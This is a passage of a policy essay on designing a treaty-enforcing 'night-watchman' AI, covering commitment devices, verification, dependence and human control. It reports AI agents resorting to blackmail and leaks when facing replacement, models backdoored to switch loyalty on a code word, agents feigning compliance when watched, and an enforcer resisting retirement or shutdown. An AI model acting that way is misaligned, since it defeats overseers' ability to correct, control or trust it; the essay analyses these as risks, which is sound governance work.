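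Neyman's enforcer would lose that advantage, since it is supposed to keep improving so that countries can safely have better AI of their own. Its testers would then have to judge systems more capable than themselves. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, describe the related problem of succession between AI systems. Each system would have to refuse to help build a successor that lacked the same guarantees, and they expect it to be extremely difficult to make this work in every generation. Such refusals would also be risky, because people may need to correct an AI system's goals after discovering a mistake.

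The other large assumption is uncontested military and economic dominance. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create the institution and give it the means to defend itself. The Baruch Plan failed at the agreement stage in 1946, so its proposed authority was never tested.

### AI as a commitment device

Rival powers might agree more easily if they could trust each other's promises. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself so that backing out is impossible or carries a heavy penalty. A commitment is credible if others believe the party will keep it.

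Patell and Guest explain why ordinary promises would be weak if one country gained overwhelming AI. They ask how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not use that advantage to destroy them. The leaders who make a promise today may be replaced, or may change their minds once they are dominant.

If a country would gain 100 units by breaking its promise and lose only 10 in reputation, its rivals would be foolish to rely on the promise. Spending 50 units now to demonstrate good faith would not help, because that money is gone whatever the country does later, and an aggressive government would spend 50 to gain 100. If the country instead put down a deposit of 120 units that it forfeited by breaking its promise, it would lose more than it gained by doing so. But somebody would have to hold the deposit where even an overwhelmingly powerful country could not seize it.

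*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that rivals with different values could agree on a compromise, jointly design AI systems to pursue it, and give those systems enough military power to enforce it. Nobody would then have to rely on another government's future goodwill. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research group, similarly proposes that the United States and China run a leading AI laboratory together, so that both countries get transformative AI at the same time and the balance of power between them is preserved.

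Game theory offers a simpler version of the same idea, in which the parties hand their decisions to computer programs and read each other's code first. The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz called the result a program equilibrium. In the earlier example of the thirteen American states, each state gained 2 units if everyone paid Congress, but 2.77 if it alone withheld. Suppose each state's program pays only if the other twelve programs are identical to it. A state that rewrites its program to withhold will cause the others to withhold too and will gain nothing instead of 2 units, so every state does best by leaving its program alone.

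This solves the free-rider problem without an army or a central treasury. But *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that such schemes can fail when the parties cannot read all the code or when someone can change it after the inspection.

Maas and Olasunkanmi propose building the restraint into each country's AI agents, which would obey their government unless an order breached a particular treaty. If Frederick II's army had worked that way in 1756, it would have refused to invade Saxony. But Frederick would first have had to choose such an army and have no other available.

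A treaty that only checks what countries are doing might not be enough. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a race between two blocs in which the first to abandon an agreement gains an advantage. If either bloc thinks the other could suddenly defect, an agreement based on verification alone becomes unstable and dangerous. An enforcer could stop the defection as well as report it.

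Binding commitments can also serve bad purposes. A government could build a system that would start a war unless its neighbours paid tribute, and then truthfully say that it could no longer stop the system. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns about extortion and brinkmanship of this kind. Rivals would therefore need to agree on which commitments AI systems may carry out, and to do so before any one of them built such a system alone.

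### Whether rivals could trust the system

Carl Shulman, who contributed to *AGI and Lock-in*, told 80,000 Hours that adversaries would at present find it very hard to trust the same AI model. He compared the problem to Windows, which Russian or Chinese security agencies can search for backdoors without being sure of finding them all. A model's makers could train it to behave normally until it encountered a particular code word, and then switch its loyalty.

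The parties could share all the training data and repeat the training to confirm that it produces the same model. Shulman thinks this would help but not be enough, since programmers have hidden vulnerabilities in open-source software that anyone could read. A fuller record would at least give a cheater more chances to make a revealing mistake. The country with weaker AI could also use its own models to cross-examine the stronger AI, because checking an argument is often easier than finding it.

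Patell and Guest add that inspecting the known systems would not be enough, because a rival would also have to be confident that nobody was training another system in a secret data centre. A model could also change after passing inspection, since anyone with a copy of its internal numbers can cheaply undo some of its safety training. The parties would therefore have to keep checking that the system in use was the one they had approved.

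In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposes a verified deal between the United States and China under which the largest training centres would publish their methods and activity. This disclosure could expose hidden biases in a system before it became powerful, but it would also require companies and governments to reveal work they now guard closely.

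Neyman expects that the major powers might mostly but not completely trust the building process. In case they trust it too little, he suggests separate American and Chinese night watchmen, with the Chinese one overseeing the United States and its allies and the American one overseeing everyone else. He admits that this leaves open what happens when the two disagree. The German Confederation likewise left open what would happen when Austria and Prussia disagreed, and the two went to war in 1866.

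Governments can sign an agreement without complete certainty. Patell and Guest argue that a rival only needs to be confident enough to prefer waiting to starting a preventive war. An enforcer requires a higher standard of proof than an ordinary treaty, because a country that was wrong about a treaty could usually rearm, but might never be able to if it was wrong about the enforcer.

### How well AI systems keep to their instructions

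Tests from 2025 or earlier give sceptics some support. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe experiments in which several leading AI agents resorted to harmful acts such as blackmail or leaking sensitive information when they faced replacement by an updated version, or when the company changed direction and altered the goal it had given them. They often disobeyed direct commands to avoid such behaviour.

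Outsiders can also make an AI system misbehave. Patell and Guest note that users have often got AI systems to behave in ways the developers wanted to prevent. Maas and Olasunkanmi add that some publicly available coding agents had security flaws that let attackers run their own code remotely. A government that hijacked an enforcer in this way would gain control of its weapons.

Good test results would not prove that an AI agent will follow a treaty either. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that an agent might appear to comply while someone is watching and break the treaty otherwise.

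The blackmail experiments are most relevant to whether a system would accept a change to its mandate. Neyman's enforcer would face such a change if the major powers used the agreed procedure to amend its duties or retire it. The experiments do not give a failure rate for an enforcer, because testers choose unusually tempting situations, today's agents do not command armies, and newer models may behave differently.

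An enforcer would also make many decisions. If each important decision carried an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of overstepping, the enforcer would have a 63 per cent chance of overstepping at least once in the first thousand. The most important decision, whether to keep to its mandate when nobody could stop it, is also the hardest to test. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that a system could behave well on every input its testers can produce and still behave badly on one they cannot produce. It suggests examining the system's internal workings as well as its behaviour, but says it is unclear how readable those workings will be in advanced AI.

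### What counts as aggression

Even if researchers solved all of this and built a system that followed its instructions perfectly, it would still need to know what to stop. China regards Taiwan as part of its territory, but Taiwan has had its own government since 1949. One of Neyman's commenters asks what the night watchman should do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people. The two governments would disagree about whether this was law enforcement or an invasion.

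In 1974 the UN General Assembly defined aggression as a state's use of armed force against the sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence of another state. This definition does not settle the case of Taiwan, because the drafters added that the word "state" did not prejudge questions of recognition. An enforcer applying the definition would first have to decide whether Taiwan was a state.

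A rule with a date would be easier to apply. It could forbid anyone to send armed forces across the lines that separated governments on, say, 1 January 2027, much as the Peace of Westphalia used 1 January 1624 as the reference date for church property. China would see that rule as favouring Taiwan, while the exception that Neyman reluctantly considers would favour China. The founders would have to settle this dispute themselves before the system had a rule to enforce.

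Fixed lines would not settle civil conflicts either. The same commenter asks whether the enforcer would intervene, or let others intervene, if a government began killing an ethnic minority that then tried to secede. In 1847, the Swiss Diet's army crossed cantonal borders to break up the Sonderbund, a league that the majority had declared illegal. An enforcer that stopped every army at a border would have saved the league, while one that upheld the Diet's decisions would have helped defeat it.

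Banning war would also change every other negotiation. Another commenter notes that governments now bargain knowing that war is the last resort. If the enforcer removed that option, each side's bargaining position would depend on what happened instead when talks failed. On Earth, the fallback could be that everyone keeps what they have. That rule would not work for unclaimed resources in space, so the founders might have to settle a difficult question they had hoped to postpone.

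AI could help with some of the drafting. Maas and Olasunkanmi note that AI agents can work with much longer treaties than people can, so negotiators could write separate rules for individual military bases or undersea cables and deal with many contingencies in advance. They also warn that longer texts can contain more contradictions and that governments may not want to settle the hardest points. Even if the text is good, an AI system skilled in law might justify a breach with an argument whose flaw its human supervisors could not find.

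### Not knowing what to commit to

A commenter on Neyman's proposal doubts that weak commitment was the real obstacle in the past. Governments can already make very strong commitments, for example by agreeing to use nuclear weapons against anyone who breaks a rule. The commenter thinks governments rarely do so because they do not know what they want to commit to.

This does not fit the American Confederation. Most of the states wanted the army, and Congress had set each state's share. If Ellsworth was right, each state lacked assurance that the others would pay. A reliable way to make each state's payment conditional on the others' might have kept the money coming.

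The objection fits Augsburg much better, because Catholics and Lutherans had not agreed on the rule for bishops. It also fits the German Confederation in its last years. In 1866 Prussia understood its promise not to make war on other members, but it no longer wanted the order that the promise protected. Binding Prussia to the rules of 1815 would have prevented the war, but it might also have given Austria a permanent veto over German unification.

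The UN's founders understood what an enforcer without a veto would mean, and the great powers refused to create one that could act against them. Better technology for enforcing commitments does not help when the strongest parties prefer to stay free, although it might make them less afraid of what the others would do with the same freedom.

Nobody would believe a threat to destroy a city over a minor breach, so nuclear threats cannot enforce detailed rules. An AI enforcer could commit to smaller responses, such as disabling the weapons involved, and carry them out reliably.

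AI might also make governments more willing to decide what they want. Shulman argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that, with very fast technological change, a war that leaders now expect in 50 or 100 years, if at all, could become a danger this year. A treaty against war or weapons of mass destruction would then become much more attractive.

*AGI and Lock-in* adds that the founders could build an institution meant to last a few decades and extend it as they learned more about what they wanted, rather than settle everything at once. That might suit governments that agree on stopping bioweapons but not on Taiwan, provided they could agree on who would decide whether to extend it.

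## Past restraints that an AI enforcer would lack, and possible substitutes

An AI enforcer that never had to ask its members for money would avoid the problem that ruined the American Congress of the 1780s. It would also lose the restraint that kept Congress out of the states' affairs. The central argument for worrying about such a system has four steps:

1. Past central authorities stayed narrow largely because they needed their members' money, troops or cooperation.
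2. An AI enforcer with its own machines and income would not need these things.
3. The main restraint on past central authorities would therefore not work on the enforcer.
4. If the enforcer is to stay narrow, its limits must come from somewhere else.

### Testing the argument from dependence

The European Union does not fit the claim about past authorities well, because written rules and judges provided part of the restraint there. In 2000 the Court of Justice annulled a ban on tobacco advertising that most governments had supported, and in 2025 it annulled two provisions of the minimum-wage directive. No member had to threaten to withhold its contributions to get either judgment.

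But the EU also lacks the staff to enforce a law that its Court has annulled. National inspectors and judges apply EU law, and they had no reason to enforce the directive once it was annulled. If the Commission had its own police in every country, it might still obey the Court, but we can't know that from the EU's history. The EU evidence suggests that written limits can restrain a central authority when many people outside it have to carry out its decisions.

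The United States after 1789 is a useful comparison because its federal government could tax and recruit soldiers directly, no longer depending on state legislatures. Its powers grew greatly over the next two centuries, but the states kept their own criminal laws, schools and taxes. Courts and elections helped the states keep these powers, as did the federal government's need for voters, jurors, clerks and soldiers from the states. An AI enforcer would not need any of these people.

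Whether an enforcer would have its own resources depends on its design. The founders would supply the first data centres and could try to keep the enforcer dependent on them. The argument applies most strongly to a system like the one in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, which might earn money in the world economy and spend it on improving itself.

### Would a well-aligned system encroach?

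One reply is that past rulers needed restraints because they wanted land, money or glory. An AI system whose only aim was to keep the peace within its mandate would have no motive to take over schools or churches, so its own aims would provide the necessary limit.

The reply is sound if researchers can build such a system and show that they have done so, but at the end of November 2026 they could not. In a letter to the British prime minister, the government's AI Security Institute (2026) wrote that there were "no known methods" for making a model act consistently as its developers intend. The letter, quoted in Faisal's *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (2026), adds that there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will work on more capable systems. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports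 that the institute found "significant limitations" in current methods.

Researchers have found that training a model to behave badly on one narrow task can make it behave badly on many others, an effect they call emergent misalignment. A commenter on Neyman's proposal infers that good behaviour spreads in the same way, so a system trained to be a good night watchman would pick up many other values and could not be politically neutral. The inference is speculative, but governments would have reason to ask about it before handing over their security.

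A system can also exceed its authority in trying to fulfil its duty. Suppose an enforcer must prevent engineered plagues. Inspecting laboratories would catch 90 per cent of attempts, and reading every biologist's private messages as well would catch 99 per cent. An enforcer whose only goal was to prevent plagues would read the messages. Emperor Ferdinand II presented his 1629 order against Protestants as enforcement of the peace of 1555, and he may well have believed it. A system that also gave enough weight to the limits on its authority would hold back, but its makers would have to decide how much is enough, and whoever can retrain the system can change that decision.

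### A document that its author can rewrite

AI companies already face a version of this problem. In January 2026 Anthropic published a revised "constitution" setting out the values its AI model Claude should follow. In *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), the political economist Andy Hall calls the document thoughtful but denies that it is a constitution. Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it, and can rewrite it at will, and nobody outside the company can stop Anthropic from departing from it.

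Hall compares this to the rule of Frederick II of Prussia, the king who invaded Saxony in 1756. Frederick favoured religious tolerance and abolished torture, but his reforms depended on him. Hall takes three principles from the history of constitutions:

1. Power must be divided. The Greek historian Polybius thought the Roman Republic was stable because consuls, senate and popular assemblies could each block the others.
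2. Constraints must be self-enforcing. Hall's example is England after 1688, where the Crown had good reasons to keep its bargain with Parliament.
3. Institutions must outlast individuals. Frederick's successors did not have to share his values, and Napoleon crushed Prussia twenty years after his death.

Anthropic's document tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power, and a model that really refused would be a check on its maker. Hall answers that the company could retrain the model to treat whatever Anthropic does as ethical. This seems right as long as one company controls the training, though employees might object or leak the plan.

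Hall wants outside bodies that can penalize the company, and amendments that the company cannot make alone. As a first step, he proposes an external board of five to seven members with access to safety tests and internal deliberations. The board could delay a model's release by 90 days for an independent review if its members voted for one or employees petitioned for one. A company that feared falling behind could promise to accept such a board once its competitors did.

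Hall cites the Oversight Board of Meta, the company that owns Facebook, as an example of an enforcer created by contract. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, draws the opposite lesson, arguing that a company that creates its own overseer also decides what the overseer may review. Facebook set up the board in 2020 to review its content decisions and eventually gave it more than $200 million. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg ended fact-checking and rewrote the rules on speech without consulting or warning the board. The episode supports Stanger's argument, since the board kept its funding and members but had no say over the most important change.

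Some of Hall's principles are more useful than others for an AI enforcer. Dividing power applies directly, because no single government should be able to retrain the system. An outside board could also delay any proposed change to the system's instructions by 90 days, giving every member time to inspect it.

Self-enforcement is much harder with an enforcer that nobody can defeat, because it would have little to lose by breaking its limits. In the coordination game, East and West could deter the centre because they would win if both resisted. Against an invincible centre, they would lose even if both resisted, so a clear written rule would only help them agree that the centre had broken it. Self-enforcement can still apply to the founders, who might fear losing the enforcer's protection if they tampered with the enforcer.

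Hall describes the danger of good policies ending when a ruler dies, as Frederick's did. A permanent AI enforcer creates the opposite danger, because it could preserve its founders' mistakes for as long as it preserved their good ideas.

### Dividing the enforcer

Neyman suggests that the night watchman could consist of several systems, much as the US federal government has three branches. One would decide how to keep the peace, a second would check that the action was within the mandate, and a third would carry it out. If the first proposed cutting off a country's electricity to stop an invasion, the second might approve disabling the tanks but not the power stations.

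The Holy Roman Empire similarly divided power between courts, which judged, and princes, who enforced their rulings. The princes had their own interests and could refuse an order, which often weakened enforcement but made it hard for a court to become a tyrant. AI systems built by the same company from the same data might lack this independence. Suppose the checking system and the acting system each miss one overstep in 100. If their failures are independent, both miss only one in 10,000. If half of each system's failures come from a shared flaw, both miss about one in 200. The founders would therefore want rival countries or companies to build the different parts.

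They could also divide the enforcer by subject, with one system to stop biological attacks, another to stop unsafe AI and a third to negotiate between countries. The atomic authority proposed in the Baruch Plan would have been specialised in this way. A system that can only inspect laboratories has fewer ways to abuse its position, although someone would have to decide which system handled a threat that didn't fit clearly into one subject.

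Neyman's scheme for an American and a Chinese watchman divides power more deeply, because rival governments would build the two systems. But the American system might try to stop an invasion of Taiwan while the Chinese system tried to stop the American one from intervening. That dispute could end in war, as the one between Austria and Prussia did in 1866.

If the United States and China agreed with each other, they could use their watchmen to impose a common policy on everyone else, as Austria and Prussia did with the Carlsbad Decrees. The American system would oversee every country outside the American alliance, so India and Brazil would live under an enforcer they had neither built nor chosen.

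A commenter prefers watchmen with completely separate jurisdictions. People could move to the jurisdiction that suited them, and war between jurisdictions would be unlikely because each would have a protector. Some watchmen would be laxer than others about new AI, which the commenter welcomes as a safeguard against worldwide tyranny.

The nearest precedent for separate enforcers is the Peace of Augsburg, which let each prince choose his territory's religion and let dissenters sell their property and leave. It kept the peace for decades, and it worked best for matters that stayed inside a territory, such as forms of worship. A virus made in a jurisdiction with lax rules could kill people everywhere, so separate enforcers would still need common rules on the worst weapons.

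They would also need someone to protect the right to leave. Ramsahoye describes a future of "meta-dystopian enclosure", in which defence is so strong that every community can seal itself off completely. AI would police the digital borders and screen out foreign ideas. In the extreme case, rulers would use AI to shape people so that they never wished to leave. Communities would be safe from conquest, but a person born in a cruel one would have no way out.

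### Keeping the enforcer dependent

Members could restore the lost restraint most directly by owning the data centres, supplying the electricity and voting on the budget each year. England after 1688 is a better model for this than the American Confederation, because Parliament gave William III enough money to govern and fight but kept control of new taxes.

Suppose ten members each host a tenth of the computers that an enforcer runs on. If the enforcer needs six-tenths of them to function, any five members can stop it by switching theirs off. That is a strong protection against encroachment, but a country planning an invasion would need only four allies to disable the enforcer first. If the enforcer can function on three-tenths, eight members must act together to stop it, which would be much harder for an aggressor but also for members with a genuine complaint. The founders would have to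 decide whether they feared encroachment or invasion more.

The founders could also spread the enforcer's machines among many countries, as Lilienthal's group proposed for atomic plants in 1946. If one government then seized the data centre on its soil, the others would have a warning, as long as the enforcer could keep running without that centre.

The switches would do little to stop the enforcer if it could rent computers elsewhere. The founders could forbid it to own property, trade or run on any machine outside the agreed sites. But Neyman wants the enforcer to keep improving so that it can safely allow others to have stronger AI. With a fixed allowance of computing power, it would improve more slowly and would have to set a lower limit on everyone else's AI. Countries that wanted better AI would then press for a larger allowance, and each increase would make the enforcer harder to stop.

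Dependence also gives the enforcer a reason to look for ways around it. Charles I tried to raise money without Parliament, and some AI agents in tests resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. Controlling an enforcer's resources is therefore a poor substitute for alignment, but it might contain a system that was well but not quite perfectly aligned.

### Amendment and expiry

Under Neyman's proposal, a consensus of the major powers could amend the enforcer's duties or retire it. The UN Charter has a similar rule, under which any permanent member can block an amendment. Such a rule lets each power block new duties it dislikes, but it also lets each power block the correction of a mistake. For example, if an enforcer meant to prevent extortion began to treat ordinary trade sanctions as extortion, a major power that often faces sanctions would benefit from the error and could refuse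 to correct it. Similarly, an EU government that favors a broad reading of the treaties by the Court of Justice can block an amendment that would reverse it.

The founders could make it easier to narrow the mandate than to widen it. If there were seven major powers, adding a duty might require all seven to agree, while removing one might require only five. But an alliance of five could then abolish the ban on invasion just before invading someone. The five-vote rule therefore couldn't apply to the central duties, and the founders would have to agree in advance on which duties those were.

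When members cannot agree on a mandate's future, an expiry date favours those who want it to end, while an open-ended mandate favours those who benefit from it. The Security Council's 1990 authorisation to use force against Iraq had no end date, and the United States and Britain relied on it for a different war in 2003. The Council's mission in Western Sahara needed regular renewal, and its mandate ran out in October 2026 after Russia vetoed an American text and Russia's own text won only three votes.

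If an AI enforcer had a known expiry date, every major country would prepare before that date to race to build its own superintelligence. Setting a separate expiry date for each of the enforcer's powers would reduce this risk. For example, its permission to search laboratories might lapse every three years unless members renewed it, while its duty to stop invasions continued. Abusive searches would then end automatically, and the world would still be protected from invasion.

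Amendment procedures and expiry dates work only if the enforcer obeys them. An enforcer that has gone wrong might refuse to retire, and an expiry date written only in its instructions would not stop it. It would be safer if members could enforce the date physically, for example by running the enforcer on chips that stop working unless several governments send a fresh code.

### Many local stewards instead of one enforcer

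Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, would avoid building a single powerful system. In *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, a talk at Google DeepMind, Tang proposes many small AI systems called Kami, after the spirits of particular places in Japanese Shinto. Each would serve one community or one task, just as the spirit of a river looks after the river and has no ambition to run the forest.

Tang warns that without limits these systems would be liable to "imperial creep". Each would therefore have a cap on its resources, a shutdown date, a pact not to expand, and a duty to get fresh democratic approval for any change in its scope. The systems would settle conflicts through shared rules, as trading countries do, and a national system would step in only where a city's system could not solve the problem. Larger systems might bring the others together for a time, but none would be permanently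 in charge.

In Stanger's hypothetical example, a county historical society keeps an AI steward trained on old deeds, newspapers and oral histories. The steward cites the box and folder behind each answer, and residents can correct its errors. Its charter lasts three years, and it retires unless the society's board votes to renew it. Stanger estimates that a first federation of 100 to 150 such institutions would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years.

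Tang's evidence comes mostly from Taiwan. When deepfake adverts for investment scams spread there in 2024, the government invited a representative sample of 447 citizens to discuss remedies online in groups of about ten. AI systems transcribed the discussions and combined the proposals. The final package won more than 85 per cent support across party lines, and new legislation followed within months. The case provides good evidence that AI can help people agree on a law, but little about whether powerful AI systems would stay within their limits or who would stop an army.

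Commenters on the talk focused on that weakness. One argued that limited AI systems are unstable, because any group that dropped its limits, by design or by accident, would gain a huge advantage. Another suggested that many separate AI systems might make a deal and in effect merge, leaving people out because they had too little to offer. Tang accepts that limited systems are unstable where attack is easier than defence, and wants to develop technologies that make defence easier. A third, more hopeful commenter thought AI systems might accept rules in exchange for access to the combined knowledge of a network of people and machines.

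The old Swiss Confederation is the closest precedent for local stewards. It lasted for centuries on easily defended land without a standing army or permanent court, but fell quickly once France attacked in strength. Local stewards could similarly avoid most of the dangers of a single enforcer if defensive technology improved as Tang hopes, but one unrestrained superintelligence could overrun them all. Tang's rule for when a national system may step in would also face the EU's difficulty with subsidiarity, since somebody has to decide whether the city could have handled the problem itself.

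Local stewards could also exist alongside an enforcer. They could do most of what communities want from AI, which would leave the enforcer with less to do and fewer excuses to expand.

### Privileges for the founders

Every design for an enforcer needs the consent of the strongest countries, because they could build rival systems or bomb the data centres. One of Neyman's commenters doubts that any major nation would give up invasion as a last resort, even to prevent a rogue superintelligence. As founders, these countries might therefore exempt themselves from some rules. Neyman reluctantly considers one such exemption, for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. A veto like those in the Security Council would be a broader exemption.

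Such exemptions go to the countries most able to start a large war, so they weaken the enforcer where it matters most. They may still be worth accepting if the alternative is no agreement, but how long they last matters a great deal. The US Constitution contains one privilege with an end date and one without. It barred Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and Congress banned it from the first day of that year. It also provides that no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. In 1790 the most populous state had about 13 times as many people as the least populous. The ratio is now more than 60 to one, and each still has two senators.

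Neyman warns against naming the United States and China in the enforcer's rules, since they might then keep their importance even if very few people still lived there. He credits Rose Hadshar with comparing this to a hypothetical old treaty that still gave the Vatican significant power today. In a real example, the UN Charter still lists as permanent members the Republic of China, whose government has ruled only Taiwan and some smaller islands since 1949, and the Soviet Union, which no longer exists. The People's Republic of China and Russia now hold those seats, but no other country has gained a permanent seat.

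The rules could use a formula instead of naming countries, such as requiring the consent of every country that produces at least a tenth of the world's output. Today that would mean the United States and China. If India passed the threshold, it would gain a vote without anyone amending the rules. But a country about to fall below the threshold would have a strong reason to change the rules while it still could, and governments would argue over the statistics.

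An AI enforcer could make its founders' privileges far more durable than those of the UN's permanent members. Countries that resent the permanent members can ignore the General Assembly, form alliances or build nuclear weapons, as India did. Neyman's enforcer would resist changes to its aims, so if the founders' exemptions were part of those aims, the strongest system in the world would defend them. The safest time to limit a privilege is therefore before the enforcer exists, when weaker countries can still withhold their cooperation.

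### Human control in the government statements of late 2026

The governments that would have to agree to an enforcer said in late 2026 that people must stay in control of AI. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that nations should adopt this as a core principle. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails that he wants in an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027:

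- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that the plan needs the support of the United States and China. China has used similar language. At talks in September, Xi Jinping proposed continuing an AI dialogue with the United States (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). On 19 November he told Donald Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump warned at the same talks that regulation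 could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

These leaders were talking about AI in general, and probably had companies' models and military systems in mind, but their principle is still a problem for an enforcer built to resist alteration. "Human control" could mean that people wrote the system's rules and can change them together, a standard Neyman's enforcer would meet, at least on paper. The term could also mean that people can stop the system whenever they see it going wrong, which is closer to the first British guardrail. Neyman's enforcer would fail that test, because it would resist a shutdown outside the agreed procedure.

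The enforcer might mistake a Chinese naval exercise for an invasion and start disabling ships. China would want to stop it within minutes, but a consensus of the major powers might take months. If China could stop the enforcer alone, it could also do so during a real invasion. The founders might give a panel of people from several countries the power to pause an operation for a few hours without changing the mandate. A pause would limit the damage from a false alarm, but it would also give a real attacker a few hours' head start.

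The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a more specific commitment. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention this agreement, though it does record that Xi raised Taiwan and that Trump said the United States did not support Taiwan independence.

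Disabling a country's weapons would surely count as a major military operation, so under this principle the enforcer would need a person's approval first. If American and Chinese officials both had to approve, each government could veto action against itself. If one approval was enough, each government could use the enforcer against the other. Officials from neutral countries might avoid both outcomes, but the United States and China would have to let foreigners authorise force against them, which no permanent member of the Security Council has ever accepted.
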